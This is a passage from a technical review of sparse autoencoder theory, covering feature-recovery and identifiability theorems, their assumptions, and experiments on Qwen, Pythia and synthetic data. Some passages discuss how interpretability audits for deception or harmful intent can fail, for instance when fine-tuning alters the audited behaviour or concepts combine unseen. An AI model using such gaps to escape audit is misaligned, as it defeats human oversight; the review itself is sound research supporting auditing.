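$$m \times \left(m^{2/3}\right)^3 = m^3 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}$$

latents. Chen and colleagues used far fewer in their simulations. With 65,536 features, for example, their SAE had about 262,000 latents, or four times as many. They explain that in real training the latents affect each other. Once one of them has learned a feature, the reconstruction accounts for it, and the others have no reason to learn it again. The proof gives up this advantage by making the SAE's output vanishingly small, so that every latent learns alone.

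The theorem also does not explain the spare latents. It guarantees that the dictionary contains the true features, but provides no test for identifying them.

The method that Chen and colleagues run on language models differs from the one in the proof in several ways:

| | Algorithm in the proof | Group Bias Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Offsets | Fixed throughout | Change every 50 updates |
| Target firing rates | One | Ten by default |
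| Influence of latents on each other | None | Each learns from what the others leave unexplained |
| Function that sets small values to zero | Smooth approximation | JumpReLU |
| Updates | A few steps, using all the data each time | Many steps on small batches |

So the proof does not include the adaptation that gives the method its name. Chen and colleagues argue that this omission doesn't matter, because with random Gaussian atoms a latent's values keep the same bell-shaped distribution during training, so a fixed offset gives a fixed firing rate. They also say that the proof would extend easily to several groups. But the argument about offsets depends on the Gaussian assumption, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a language model's activations.

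### Results on language models

The 2025 experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The researchers trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents at three layers, on 100 million tokens of code or Wikipedia text. At the same sparsity, Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed activations about as well as TopK, and better than both an SAE with the usual penalty on the sum of the coefficients and the single-target version of the method. Results barely changed with the number of groups once there were ten or more and the highest target was large enough, so the method needs less tuning than TopK.

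The consistency results are less favourable. The researchers trained three runs of each method and counted the latents that had a close match in both other runs. The new method beat TopK, but the SAE with the ordinary penalty, which has no recovery theorem, beat the new method in three of the four comparisons. All four comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33) by one of two measures of peak activity, so they don't show whether the other 99.7% are reproducible.

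None of these results tests recovery, since nobody knows the model's true features. Chen and colleagues leave to future work any experiments on whether their latents affect the model's behaviour. They can claim a method that competes well with TopK and a theorem about a simpler, related method. The conference version extends the experiments to models of up to two billion parameters and changes "Provable Feature Recovery" in the title to "Theory-Grounded Feature Recovery". The new wording fits better, although the abstract still describes the theorem as covering "this algorithm".

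### Correct atoms with the wrong codes

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary SAEs. They also assume $x = Dz$ with non-negative codes, and let each feature be present independently with a small probability. Their SAE has no offsets, and its encoder uses the same weights as its decoder. For dictionaries in which overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, they prove that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error. The code that the SAE then produces is

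$$\hat z = \sigma(D^\top D z),$$

and this generally differs from $z$, because $D^\top D$ mixes features whose atoms overlap.

One of the paper's examples has three features in two dimensions, with atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The true code $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$ gives the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE returns $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$, which reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the strongest feature has shrunk to 0.2, the second strongest has dropped to 0, and the weakest now looks like the strongest.

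The SAE may not be to blame here. The second and third atoms cancel, so any code in which the second coefficient exceeds the third by 0.2 gives the same activation. The later layers receive only that activation, so they can't recover the two features' strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 either. Arguably, the SAE has correctly described what the network represents at that point.

Their other example shows a real encoder error. Three atoms point 120 degrees apart, and the SAE turns the code $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ into $(0.3, 0, 0)$. Because the atoms sum to zero, the code $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ produces the same activation as the true code, so no method could distinguish the two. A search for the sparsest exact code would have found $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, but the SAE loses the second feature and reconstructs the activation badly.

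Both problems disappear if the features are so rare that an activation almost never contains more than one. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the SAE recovers the features exactly, and that the solution is unique if the SAE has as many latents as features. An SAE on a language model typically has dozens of latents active per token, so this limit is unlikely to apply.

The two papers do not contradict each other. Chen and colleagues assume that atoms are nearly perpendicular, and their negative offsets cut off the small overlaps that remain. Cui and colleagues study atoms that overlap strongly, and they use no offsets. Chen and colleagues' theorem concerns only the atoms, while an auditor reads the codes. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the general point that even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does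 not guarantee recovery of the code.

Cui and colleagues' remedy starts from the difference between the error an SAE minimises and the one we care about. With the true dictionary, the reconstruction error is $\|D(z - \hat z)\|^2$, while the error in the code is $\|z - \hat z\|^2$. Writing $\delta = z - \hat z$, the gap is

$$\delta^\top (D^\top D - I)\,\delta,$$

which the researcher can't change. If the loss weights each entry of the activation by a chosen factor, and $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the gap becomes $\delta^\top (D^\top \Gamma^2 D - I)\,\delta$. Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight to the entries that mix the most features. Since nobody can observe which these are, they use an entry's variance as a stand-in and give low-variance entries less weight.

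On artificial data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAE came closer to the true code than an ordinary one when activations contained many features, and it reconstructed the activations about equally well. On Pythia-160M, the average auto-interpretability score rose by 3.8 percentage points, with gains at all 12 layers. A milder weighting gave smaller gains and slightly lower scores at two layers. Reweighting also brought improvements on an image model. The artificial data give better evidence because the true code was available for comparison. On Pythia, the higher score shows that the latents became easier to describe, possibly because the loss now gives less weight to the parts of the activation that are hard to interpret.

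An earlier version of the paper, *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, gave extreme sparsity, a sparse encoder and enough latents as the necessary and sufficient conditions for identifiability. The later version emphasises the failure and describes SAEs as an approximation tool.

### A benchmark with known features

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) introduces the Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic dataset that strictly satisfies the linear representation hypothesis and whose true features are all known. In one test with four true directions, an SAE reached a loss near zero although none of its atoms aligned with any of them.

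For example, suppose there are two true atoms, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with non-negative coefficients, and an SAE has three latents whose encoder and decoder directions are both $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The activation $(1,0)$ makes the first two latents active at 0.71 each, and their decoder outputs sum to $(1,0)$. The SAE also reconstructs every other combination of the two features exactly, with at most two latents active. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ therefore has zero error and no correct atom. Setting $k = 1$ would rule this out when only one feature is ever present, but a researcher who doesn't know the true features doesn't know the right $k$ either.

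Tang and colleagues also show that training can stop at a poor solution. Suppose there are the same two true atoms and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. The first latent responds to both features and its atom points halfway between the true atoms, while the second latent is dead. No small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error, so gradient descent makes no progress, although a perfect solution exists. They use solutions like this to explain dead latents and latents that respond to unrelated concepts.

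The analysis replaces the SAE's loss with a simpler one that treats each feature separately. The replacement is accurate only if the average activation contains far fewer than one feature, the same extreme sparsity that Cui and colleagues needed. The theory therefore describes the failures in a setting much simpler than a language model.

Their remedy, *feature anchoring*, constrains some of the SAE's latents to directions the researcher already knows. (These are unrelated to the anchor features of factor analysis.) Tang and colleagues report much better recovery on artificial data and improvements on real activations. But a researcher could use a known direction without an SAE, so the method is most valuable if anchoring a few known features helps to recover the unknown ones.

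### Can anyone check the assumptions?

The recovery theorem is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the number of features grows without limit. Conditions such as "nearly perpendicular" and "far below $1/\sqrt{m}$" therefore have no fixed cut-off for testing a particular model. Simulations can suggest a cut-off, as they did for features that occur together, but only for the kind of data simulated.

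The number of features per activation is hard to check because the obvious measurement, the number of active latents, depends on the sparsity the researcher chose. A large reconstruction error could mean either that activations are not sparse sums of atoms or that training went badly, and the rotated example shows that zero error is also inconclusive.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that near-perpendicularity is difficult to verify on real data. Researchers can measure the angles between an SAE's learned atoms, but those may not be the true ones. Random Gaussian directions are even less plausible, since related concepts probably have related directions. Chen and colleagues hope to extend the proof to atoms that are only nearly perpendicular.

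The assumptions about frequency are easier to judge, and they look false. The latents of trained SAEs differ enormously in how often they are active. Concepts such as dogs and terriers also occur together, and a researcher could measure this for any labelled pair without an SAE. This co-occurrence matters only if the model has a separate feature for each concept, but a language model very likely has some such pairs.

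The requirements on the SAE itself concern settings the researcher controls. But the right firing rate and number of latents depend on the number and strength of the true features, which are unknown.

One response is to look for something easier to identify than features. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat a model's layers as steps in time and approximate the change from one layer to the next by a matrix acting on a chosen set of functions of the activation. They prove that, under their assumptions, one can estimate the matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how its main components grow or shrink) from enough data, up to order. On Qwen3-8B, the estimation error fell at the predicted rate. But the associated components were worse than principal components at predicting the effects of disabling parts of a model. Dhor and Chen conclude that they can identify a fingerprint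 of the model, but not one that people can read.

### Changing the model to fit the dictionary

Another response is to change the model until the assumptions are closer to true. Barez and colleagues include feature-sparse training among the methods that make a model interpretable by design. A researcher could do this to an existing model by training an SAE, freezing its dictionary, and inserting the SAE into the model so that later layers receive the reconstruction $D\hat z$ instead of the activation. The researcher would then fine-tune the model's weights until its predictions were good again.

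If the SAE stays in place, everything the later layers receive from that point is a sparse sum of known atoms. This makes one assumption true by construction. It also keeps the later layers from using information in the reconstruction error, as DeepMind's probes had been able to do. The other assumptions could still fail. Features could occur together or overlap as much as before, and a latent that responded to deception before fine-tuning might respond to something else afterwards, because the layers that feed it have changed.

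The main drawback is that auditors examine a modified model instead of the original. If a company deploys the modified version, the audit applies to the right model, but the company has to accept any loss of capability. If it deploys the original, an audit that finds no problems is weak evidence, because fine-tuning may have removed or altered the behaviour the auditors were looking for. They could compare the two models' outputs on many inputs, but the outputs could match on every test and still differ in the rare situations that an audit is meant to cover.

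## Identifiable sparse autoencoders: a design built from a theorem

Researchers who don't want to change the model can change the SAE instead. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues worked out conditions under which two training runs must give nearly the same result, then modified the TopK SAE to bring it closer to meeting them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' assumptions, these conditions are about the trained SAEs, so a researcher can measure some of them.

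Their definition of consistency is also stricter than the dictionary-similarity score. It requires that a single reordering of the latents, with some signs flipped, align both the atoms and the codes to within a small error on essentially every activation. The codes matter to an auditor because they show which latents are active on a suspicious passage.

### Why the same dictionary can give different codes

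Take four atoms in two dimensions:

$$(1,0),\quad (0,1),\quad \frac{(1,\,0.5)}{1.118},\quad \frac{(0.5,\,1)}{1.118}.$$

An SAE that uses two atoms at a time can rebuild the activation $(1,1)$ exactly with coefficients of 1 on both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, or with coefficients of 0.745 on both slanted atoms. Two runs could therefore learn the same dictionary and still have no active latent in common on this activation. If the four atoms stood for different concepts, auditors of the two runs would report entirely different concepts.

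Nelson and colleagues generalise this example into an impossibility theorem. For any $k$ from 2 up to the number of dimensions, and any dictionary size of at least $k+2$, they construct a bad dictionary. For every continuous encoder that uses at most $k$ of its atoms and stays within the error limit, another continuous encoder meets the same limits but activates different latents on some input. The construction starts with $k$ perpendicular atoms and adds two slanted ones in the plane of the last two of these, as in the example. Every remaining atom lies in the space that the first $k$ atoms span.

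So a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. But the theorem shows that bad dictionaries exist, not that training finds them. With 40 active latents and 768-dimensional activations, all the atoms of the constructed dictionary would lie in a 40-dimensional subspace, so an SAE that used it would reconstruct real activations very badly. The rival encoder can also be any continuous function, whereas a standard SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a cut-off. According to the paper's abstract, the theory shows that different runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. The theorem doesn't establish that, and the evidence comes from retraining SAEs.

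### A condition that makes codes unique

In the example, the difference between the two codes is $(1, 1, -0.745, -0.745)$. This vector has length 1.76, but the dictionary maps it to zero, so nobody can see the difference in the activation. The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) rules this out. A dictionary has the property at order $s$ with constant $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

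for every code $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. In other words, a rebuilt activation must have roughly the same length as its code. The difference between two codes with $k$ active latents each has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so the codes are unique if the property holds at order $2k$ with $\delta$ below 1.

The RIP is more useful than the spark condition because it allows for errors. Suppose that $z$ and $z'$ both rebuild an activation to within $\varepsilon$. Then $D(z - z')$ has length at most $2\varepsilon$, and the left-hand inequality gives

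$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

So if both runs have the same dictionary and small errors, their codes must be close. The spark condition only rules out different sparse codes with exactly the same reconstruction, so it doesn't limit how far apart the codes can be when there are errors.

Nobody can check the RIP for a large dictionary, because it covers every possible group of $2k$ atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the inequality only for groups that occur, a condition they call the *approximate restricted isometry property* (aRIP). For any two activations, the inequality must hold for every set of coefficients on the atoms active in either one. A researcher can estimate how well a trained SAE meets the aRIP by sampling activations, but it gives no guarantee when the model combines concepts in a new way.

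### The identifiability theorem

The main theorem covers two SAEs trained separately on activations from the same distribution. It requires five things:

- Both SAEs satisfy aRIP with a constant $\delta$ below 1.
- For every atom, some two activations share that atom and no other. This is *sufficient richness*, and it fails if two atoms always occur together.
- Activations that use the same $k$ atoms vary enough in their coefficients. This is *sufficient diversity*, and a number $\zeta$ measures it. Stack $k$ codes with the same active latents into a $k \times k$ matrix, and $\zeta$ is a lower bound on its smallest singular value, which is zero if the codes don't span all $k$ directions.
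- Each SAE rebuilds every activation to within $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is below a limit given further on.
- No activation is longer than some bound $B$.

Under these conditions, a single reordering with sign flips aligns the two SAEs. Each atom lies within $2\rho$ of its partner, where

$$\rho = \left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2},$$

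and the two codes for any activation differ by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} + \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\rho\,(B+\varepsilon)}{1-\delta}.$$

The first term is the bound for a shared dictionary, and the second accounts for the mismatch between dictionaries. For any fixed $\delta$ below 1, both vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. They grow when more latents are active, atoms overlap more, or the codes vary less.

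The proof treats an SAE as a collection of flat *patches*, where each patch is the space spanned by $k$ atoms that are active together. It has four steps:

1. Because of aRIP, two different patches of the same SAE are always separated by some minimum angle.
2. Activations from a patch of one SAE must also lie near a patch of the other, since both reconstruct them well. If these activations point in enough different directions, the two patches must nearly coincide.
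3. Richness provides two patches that meet only along atom $i$. The corresponding patches in the other SAE must also meet along exactly one atom, which is the partner of atom $i$.
4. Once the atoms match, the argument for a shared dictionary, with an allowance for small differences between the atoms, shows that the codes match.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem also moves from groups of atoms to single atoms, but it assumes samples from every possible group, while the theorem here involves only the groups that occur. This theorem also doesn't assume that the model stores its concepts as a sparse sum of directions, so the activations could lie on a curved surface, provided that flat patches approximate it closely.

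How closely is the problem. The proof needs $\rho \le \sqrt{1-\delta}/4$. Nelson and colleagues scale activations to length one, so $\zeta$ can't be much larger than 1. Even with $\zeta = 1$, perpendicular atoms ($\delta = 0$) and 40 active latents, the limit is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{24\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.007.$$

Real atoms can't match this. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, $\delta$ is about 0.75, and the limit on the error falls to about 0.001. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model have errors of around 0.4, and the theorem requires the limit to hold on every activation, not just on average.

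The bound on the codes is also loose. In the most favourable case it is about 480 times the error $\varepsilon$, so guaranteeing codes that agree to within a tenth of their length would require an error of about 0.0002. Nelson and colleagues say that more careful work could tighten the constants. For now, the theorem can guide SAE design, but it doesn't guarantee identifiability for any SAE in the paper.

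### Three changes to the TopK SAE

An ordinary TopK SAE allows only positive coefficients, so when activations vary in both directions along a line, it needs two latents with opposite atoms. These atoms cancel, so any group containing both violates the RIP. Nelson and colleagues instead keep the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, following a 2025 proposal by Zhu and colleagues.

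If opposite directions often represent different concepts, as Chen and colleagues assume, a signed latent would be harder to interpret because it would need two descriptions, one for each sign.

**A conditioning penalty.** The second change adds a term to the loss that discourages overlap between atoms that are active together. For a group $S$ of atoms of length one, the penalty is equivalent to

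$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{j \in S,\, j \ne i} (d_i^\top d_j)^2,$$

the sum of an atom's squared cosine similarities with the others in the group, averaged over the group. It is zero if the atoms are perpendicular, about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, and 1.32 for the four atoms in the example.

Pooling the active atoms of every pair of activations would take too much computation, so for each activation the algorithm takes the $2k$ latents with the largest values before the cut-off. These are the $k$ that will be active and the next $k$, which are the most likely to be confused with them. But $R$ measures average overlap, while the theorem depends on the worst case, so a low $R$ does not prove that $\delta$ is below 1.

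**A multi-step encoder.** The standard encoder computes the code in one pass. Nelson and colleagues let it correct itself, using a design that Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010. Starting from $z^{(0)} = 0$, it computes

$$z^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\big(Mz^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big)$$

five times, where $M$ is an extra learned matrix and $\text{AbsTopK}_k$ keeps the $k$ largest coefficients by absolute value.

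To see why this helps, ignore the offset and choose $W = D^\top$ and $M = I - D^\top D$. The expression in brackets becomes

$$z^{(i-1)} + D^\top\big(x - Dz^{(i-1)}\big),$$

which is the last guess plus a correction for whatever it failed to explain. Suppose the atoms are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the true code is $(1,1)$, so that the activation is $(1.6, 0.8)$. The first pass gives 1.6 for both coefficients, because each atom also picks up part of the other. The next four passes give 0.64, 1.22, 0.87 and 1.08. With only two atoms, a well-chosen $W$ could find the answer in one pass, but when there are more atoms than dimensions no single pass can do this for every code.

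Nelson and colleagues say that the changes scale extremely well. On 512 million activations, the full design trained in about five hours, compared with four for the plain TopK SAE. But they tested it only with 4,096 latents. If $M$ is a full matrix, it has about 17 million entries at that size and 4.3 billion with 65,536 latents, so the memory and compute needed could grow quickly.

### Results on artificial data

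The artificial activations have 768 entries and come from 4,096 true atoms. In an easier version, the atoms point in independent random directions, and in a harder one they form clusters, so some are similar. The researchers drew every coefficient from a bell curve centred on zero and kept only the largest in absolute value. They trained several SAEs of each kind with different random seeds, matched atoms across runs, and compared both dictionaries and codes. *Code overlap* is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

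| Design | Dictionary similarity, random atoms | Code overlap, random atoms | Dictionary similarity, clustered atoms | Code overlap, clustered atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.633 | 0.149 |
| Signed coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.804 | 0.393 |
| Signed, with penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.843 | 0.497 |
| Full design | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.932 | 0.873 |

With random atoms, the full design gives almost the same SAE every time. In the row for signed coefficients, the dictionaries agree well, at 0.935, but fewer than half of the latents active in either run are active in both. This shows why Nelson and colleagues measure codes separately.

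The low overlap in this case comes from the encoder. When the researchers replaced it with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time to explain what is left of the activation, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914 with the same dictionaries. Adding the multi-step encoder closed the gap without any search. The penalty made no difference with random atoms, which are already well conditioned, and helped somewhat with clustered ones.

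The gain from signed coefficients is probably weak evidence about language models. Half of the true coefficients in these data are negative, so a plain TopK SAE would need 8,192 atoms to represent them. It had only 4,096, so it was bound to do badly, whereas Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs did well on artificial data.

### Results on a language model

The researchers then trained the same four designs on activations from Pythia-160M, again with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time:

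| Design | Squared reconstruction error | Penalty $R$ | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Sparse-probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.909 |
| Signed coefficients | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.906 |
| Signed, with penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.907 |
| Full design | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.908 |

The full design was nearly perfect on artificial data, but on real data it had slightly lower dictionary similarity and code overlap than the plain TopK SAE. Its overlap of 0.375 means two runs share roughly 22 of their 40 active latents on a typical token, compared with 23 for plain TopK. Signed coefficients alone did best, with about 31 shared, and adding the penalty reduced this to about 28.

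The full design did better on another measure, the distance between matched codes relative to their length, which fell from 0.492 for plain TopK to 0.297, although signed coefficients alone reached 0.212. The most likely explanation is that two runs of the full design have similar large coefficients but differ in which small ones they include. This is good enough for identifying the main content of an activation, but less helpful to an auditor looking for a faint sign of something unusual.

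The abstract claims lower reconstruction error and improved stability. On Pythia, only the full design had lower error than plain TopK, and it was more stable by one measure of code stability but not by the other.

The theorem also doesn't explain which designs did well. Signed coefficients improved stability the most, and they didn't change $R$. The penalty lowered $R$ almost to the level of random directions, and stability fell. The full design had the smallest reconstruction error and the lowest overlap. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the errors are far above its limit, but they weaken the case for using $R$ and reconstruction error as guides to stability in real SAEs.

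Nelson and colleagues offer evidence that conditioning still matters. When they used orthogonal matching pursuit to compute the codes on Pythia, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, even though the dictionaries agreed slightly less. However, the algorithm was less consistent than the SAE's own encoder for all four designs, whereas on artificial data it was at least as good. A real activation is probably not an exact sum of 40 atoms, and the last few atoms picked may explain so little that a small difference between dictionaries changes which ones the algorithm picks.

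The researchers suspect the remaining obstacle is training. The full design's lower error shows that it could represent better solutions, but gradient descent seems to reach a different one each time. The pattern was similar on activations from DINOv2, an image model, except that the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. The full design again had the lowest error and the lowest overlap, at 0.356.

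### Whether the more stable SAEs were more useful

Nelson and colleagues also ran SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, on the Pythia dictionaries. In sparse probing, the four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909, with plain TopK marginally the best. A gap in code overlap between 0.375 and 0.631 therefore had no practical effect on this task. This is not surprising, because people who train probes choose latents afresh for each SAE and do not need the same ones to reappear in the next.

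Two other tests involve switching latents off. One measures whether this removes an accidental correlation that a classifier has learned. Plain TopK did best at 0.381, and the full design did worst at 0.293. Nelson and colleagues think the test may favour TopK, because when coefficients can't be negative, a zero clearly means that a concept is absent. The other test measures whether switching off the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts unaffected. The full design scored 0.044, plain TopK 0.043 and signed coefficients without the penalty 0.031.

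The penalty improved on signed coefficients alone in both tests, and matched or slightly beat them in the rest. Nelson and colleagues suggest that better conditioning may help with downstream tasks, but the evidence is weak because the differences are small and come from one small model. The full design's clearest advantage was that replacing activations with its reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions least, with a loss of 3.906 against 3.974 for plain TopK. That advantage follows from its lower reconstruction error and would matter regardless of identifiability.

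These results are hard to compare with those of other designs because, as *Beyond SAEs* (2026) notes, studies in this area differ in dictionary size, sparsity and training procedure. Its method also aims for consistent dictionaries and codes but infers a code separately for each activation. Initialization can also affect comparisons. A 2025 study found that building each atom as a weighted average of data points, as Archetypal SAEs do, made dictionaries more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that this stability is an artefact of how the researchers initialized training and measured agreement. Runs that shared the same set of data points had identical dictionaries before training began. Nelson and colleagues gave each run its own seed and used the same training recipe for all four designs, so their comparison is fairer in this respect.

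### What formalising the proof revealed

Nelson and colleagues later formalised their proofs, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The formalisation showed that the original diversity assumption was too weak to support the theorem.

The problem was in the second step of the proof, which matches a patch of one SAE to a patch of the other. The original assumption guaranteed one batch of $k$ activations from the patch with sufficiently varied codes. If the other SAE uses the same active latents for the whole batch, the two patches must nearly coincide. But the other SAE might use different latents for different activations in the batch. To rule this out, the original proof applied the matching argument to each set of latents separately, but that argument only works if the whole batch lies near a single patch.

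For example, let $k = 2$ and suppose that all activations on one patch lie along two lines in its plane, in the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. One activation from each line makes a varied batch, so the original assumption holds. But another SAE could cover each line with a separate patch, the two tilted out of the plane in different directions. Both SAEs would reconstruct the activations perfectly, yet no patch of the second SAE would match the original plane.

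The repaired assumption requires the codes on each patch to fill a region with positive volume. In the small case, the activations would have to fill part of the plane. Each tilted patch meets the plane only in a line, so finitely many tilted patches can't cover any region of the plane. In general, the other SAE has finitely many sets of active latents, so at least one set must account for a part of the region with positive volume. That part contains a varied batch, so the rest of the proof follows.

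The revised proof also adds a step showing that the matching of atoms agrees with the matching of patches, and it tightens the limit on reconstruction error. In the most favourable case, the limit drops from about 0.04 to the 0.007 given earlier.

The repair makes the theorem harder to apply. If the other SAE divides a patch among many sets of latents, the share any one set must cover is small, and the codes in a small share may barely vary in some direction. By a rough calculation, with 1,000 such sets and 40 active latents, $\zeta$ can be no more than about 0.001, and the permitted error shrinks in proportion. The assumption is also practically impossible to check on real text. There are about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 of 4,096 latents, so a researcher will probably see most combinations once, if at all, and can't tell whether their codes fill a region.

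A Lean proof now confirms that the explicit bounds on atoms and codes follow from the formal assumptions. It also shows that two of the original assumptions were unnecessary. One was that any two atoms appear in some pair of activations with no active atoms in common. The other was that each code is the best possible fit given its active latents.

Some of the argument hasn't been checked in Lean. The formal version assumes that any sufficiently large part of a patch contains a varied batch, which Nelson and colleagues derive from the repaired assumption in an ordinary written proof. The formal impossibility theorem guarantees only that the two encoders disagree on some input, while the main text makes the stronger claim that they disagree with positive probability.

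### What the theorem does not cover

Nelson and colleagues do not claim that an SAE satisfying aRIP recovers the true features. Their proof treats the two SAEs as two ways of writing the same activations, so it would also apply to the true features if they formed a dictionary with the same number of atoms, always had $k$ active at once, and met the theorem's other conditions. The SAE would then have to match them. But these conditions on the true features are the kind of assumption that Chen and colleagues needed, and nobody can check them.

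They also note that they tested only TopK SAEs, that 4,096 latents may be too few to represent Pythia's activations properly, and that artificial data still differ considerably from real data. A larger study might therefore find a different ranking of the four designs.

The guarantee is also limited to the distribution of the training data, because aRIP and the richness condition both describe groups of latents that occur in those data. If an audited model combined concepts that had never appeared together in the training text, their atoms could overlap heavily without anyone having measured it. Two SAEs that met every condition of the theorem and agreed on all the training text could then give different codes for the resulting activation.

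## Guarantees that depend on paired data, and the causal argument for them

Nelson and colleagues tried to make dictionaries reproducible by redesigning the SAE. Moran and Aragam describe how collecting data under several conditions can also make a model identifiable. Geneticists do this when they switch off particular genes and measure how the rest of the cell responds. The approach suits language models because researchers can produce as many texts as they like and compare the activations.

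### Training on differences

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on the difference between the activations of two texts. (Shruti Joshi also led *Position*, the 2026 paper on causal inference.) They give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase expresses five concepts, but only three of them differ. If an activation is a linear function of the concepts, $x = Dc$, then

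$$x' - x = D(c' - c),$$

and everything the two texts share cancels.

The subtraction also avoids the problem of superposition. The columns of $D$ can't all be linearly independent if there are more concepts than dimensions, but the differences involve only the set $V$ of concepts that change in at least one pair. If $V$ has no more members than the activation has dimensions, its columns can be independent. If they are independent and known, each difference determines the size of every change.

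The *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE) has a linear encoder and a linear decoder, each with an offset. Its latents can be negative because a concept can decrease as well as increase. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of non-zero latents below a limit $\beta$. In practice, the sum of the latents' absolute values replaces this count, as in an ordinary SAE.

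Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that the SSAE's latents match the true changes, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts, and the columns of $D$ for $V$ are linearly independent.
- For any two concepts in $V$, some pairs of texts change the first and leave the second alone.
- When several concepts change together, the sizes of their changes vary freely instead of keeping a fixed ratio.
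- The SSAE has exactly as many latents as $V$ has concepts, $\beta$ equals the true average number of changes per pair, and training finds the best solution.

The proof first shows, without using sparsity, that perfect reconstruction determines the latents up to an invertible linear map. Any remaining mixing raises the average number of active latents, so only unmixed latents keep that average within $\beta$. For instance, a latent that blends colour and texture is active when either one changes, including on some pairs where a pure colour latent would be zero.

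No pair needs to isolate a single concept. The condition can hold even if every pair changes all but one of the concepts in $V$. For example, if there are three concepts and every pair changes two of them, the differences lie in three planes, and any two of these planes meet along the direction of one concept.

The practical benefit is for steering. If the theorem applies, each decoder column is a *steering vector* that changes only one concept. Without the sparsity step, each column could change every concept in $V$.

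### When two concepts always change together

In the position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that the SSAE can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. A short calculation shows how badly it fails. Let $a$ be the direction for sentiment and $b$ the direction for topic, and let $s$ and $t$ be the sizes of the changes. Every difference is $sa + tb$, with both numbers non-zero. We can also write it as

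$$sa + tb = \frac{s+t}{2}(a+b) + \frac{s-t}{2}(a-b).$$

If $s$ and $t$ vary freely, both coefficients on the right are almost always non-zero. The blended directions therefore reconstruct the data as well as the true ones, with the same number of active latents. So do nearly all other pairs of directions in the plane, which makes the equivalence class about as large as possible. If the changes instead keep a fixed ratio, say $t = 2s$, every difference is a multiple of $a + 2b$, and one latent is enough for both concepts.

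It doesn't help much to add pairs in which only the topic changes. For any number $c$,

$$sa + tb = s(a - cb) + (t + cs)b.$$

When only the topic changes, $s$ is zero and one latent is active. When both change, two are active, so the code is as sparse as the true one for every value of $c$. The SSAE will find the topic direction, but its sentiment direction may contain any amount of topic, and steering with it would then change the topic too. To rule this out, the data must include pairs in which only the sentiment changes. In those pairs $t = 0$, and the wrong code uses two latents instead of one.

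This method also fails to resolve the ambiguity over harmful intent in DeepMind's test. In the small model used there, every harmful request adds a multiple of $d_i = 0.6h + 0.8e_i$ to the activation, where $h$ stands for harmful intent and $e_i$ for the kind of harm. Any difference between two such activations is a combination of the $d_i$. If the kinds of harm are the model's basic concepts, suitable pairs satisfy the theorem's assumptions and the SSAE recovers those concepts. If harmful intent is a separate concept, it always changes in a fixed ratio with the kind of harm, so the theorem does not apply. The SSAE would learn the same directions in both cases, and a researcher could not tell from the data whether the guarantee applied to them.

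### What the experiments tested

On artificial differences built from three, four and ten known concepts, the SSAE's latents had an average correlation of at least 0.99 with the true changes. An affine baseline scored between 0.77 and 0.87. The data met the theorem's conditions, so this result mainly confirms that training can find the solution.
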